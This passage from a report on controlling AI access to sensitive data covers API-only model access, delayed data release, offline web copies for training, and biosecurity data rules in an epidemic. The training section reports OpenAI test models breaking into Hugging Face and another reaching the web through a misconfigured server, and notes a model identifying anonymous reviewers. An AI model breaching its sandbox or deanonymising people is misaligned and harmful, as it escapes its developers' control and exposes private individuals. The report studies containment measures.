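Access through an API would prevent the kind of retraining that partly restored Evo 2's knowledge of viruses. It can't prevent an approved user from misusing the answers or from collecting enough of them to help train another model. Carter and Butchello also note that anyone with the code, the training data and enough computing power can build an equivalent model. Restricting the weights therefore achieves little if the data are public and training is cheap.

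The University of Virginia academic, who serves on promotion committees, worries that the plan gives university scientists little reason to take part. Such committees took years to give researchers credit for open software, and most wouldn't recognise a restricted release as a comparable achievement. Hosting a tool also costs money long after the research grant ends. Carter and Butchello recommend that funders offer free or cheap computing to developers who follow the rules, which would help with hosting costs but not with promotion.

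### Delaying the data

A developer can also give an AI complete data after a delay. This works best when the information goes out of date. Suppose a sensor reading provides 10 bits about a system's state, and uncertainty about that state grows by one bit an hour. The reading then provides 6 bits about the current state after four hours and none after ten. An AI that sees only yesterday's ship positions will have trouble intercepting a ship today.

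Delay does little to hide facts that stay the same. A year-old location record still shows where someone lives, unless they have moved, and an AI can learn as much from a virus's genome next year as it can now. It can also learn ships' usual routes from their old positions and use them to predict where the ships are now.

Delaying access to lasting facts helps mainly by giving people time to prepare. Security researchers often wait to publish a software flaw until the manufacturer has fixed it, because the details are much less useful to attackers once most people have installed the fix. Delaying biological data would help in the same way only if someone used the time to develop a defence, and it would hold back scientists who need the data to develop one.

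### Training without the live web

In 2026 OpenAI stopped giving its most advanced models live internet access during training, after its test models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published in August, describes new barriers between its riskier research systems and the internet. On 20 September, another model reached the web through a misconfigured server, and OpenAI suspended its main training for almost two weeks.

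*OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* (Kitson, 2026) reports that the models now use a stored copy of the web, and that live access will stay off until OpenAI has developed stronger security. According to IANS's *Rogue AI threat* (2026), the company cited the current limits of alignment research, monitoring systems and internet security. Anthropic has also turned off live web access for its internal evaluations.

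Giving a model an offline copy of online material instead of a live connection serves containment more than coarsening. Without a live connection, the model can't break into outside systems, send messages or order an experiment. It also can't test guesses against a real login screen or look up anything published after the copy was made.

The stored pages keep all their detail, however, so a model can still link records to any names in those pages. It also keeps what it learned earlier, which was enough for Claude Fable 5.2 to identify many anonymous reviewers. Removing web access therefore makes the most difference for people and facts the model has learned little about.

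A developer can coarsen a stored copy of the web by deleting pages, blurring figures or replacing names before the model reads it. The developer can't do this with the live web, because other people add new pages all the time.

Isolation is expensive. OpenAI says its new security standards have brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", and in August many of its research tasks were still on hold. Kitson reports that complete isolation isn't feasible yet, because some monitoring and testing need outside connections. The rule covers only training, so it doesn't limit what a released model can look up for its users.

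### Would controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?

The same University of Virginia academic argues in *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) that data controls could do the most harm at the start of an epidemic, when scientists need to share results quickly. Scientists published the first genome of the virus on 10 January 2020, before most governments had begun an emergency response. Within weeks, laboratories around the world were studying how the virus binds to human cells. Moderna and BioNTech were using such data to choose vaccine candidates before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March.

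Much of this work might have fallen under the two strictest of Bloomfield and colleagues' Biosecurity Data Levels, because it linked particular mutations to the virus's ability to enter cells or escape antibodies. Even a short delay could have held up vaccines, tests and forecasts of the disease's spread.

Bloomfield and colleagues' exemption for major outbreaks is meant to prevent such delays. In a later version of the proposal, they suggest that governments set up expert panels to grant it. The academic replies that deciding whether to grant it would be hardest when it mattered most. In January 2020, a panel would have had to judge a virus of unknown reach, and it might not have met yet.

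This objection is strong for the functional studies but weaker for the first genome, because a plain genome sequence belongs to the lowest restricted level, where the controls would be lightest. Approved researchers could also keep working under the proposal. One existing secure environment, the National COVID Cohort Collaborative in the United States, supports research on COVID patients. But it holds health records, so it does not show that laboratories could have exchanged virus data just as quickly in the first weeks of the pandemic.

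The academic supports setting rules in advance and asks for an exemption that doesn't require lengthy deliberation during an outbreak. One option would be to approve researchers beforehand, so that they could share restricted data with one another from the first day. Another would be to lift the controls automatically, for example once several countries had reported cases. An automatic rule would be faster than a panel, but it would open the data to everyone, including people who might misuse it, and nobody could make the data secret again afterwards.
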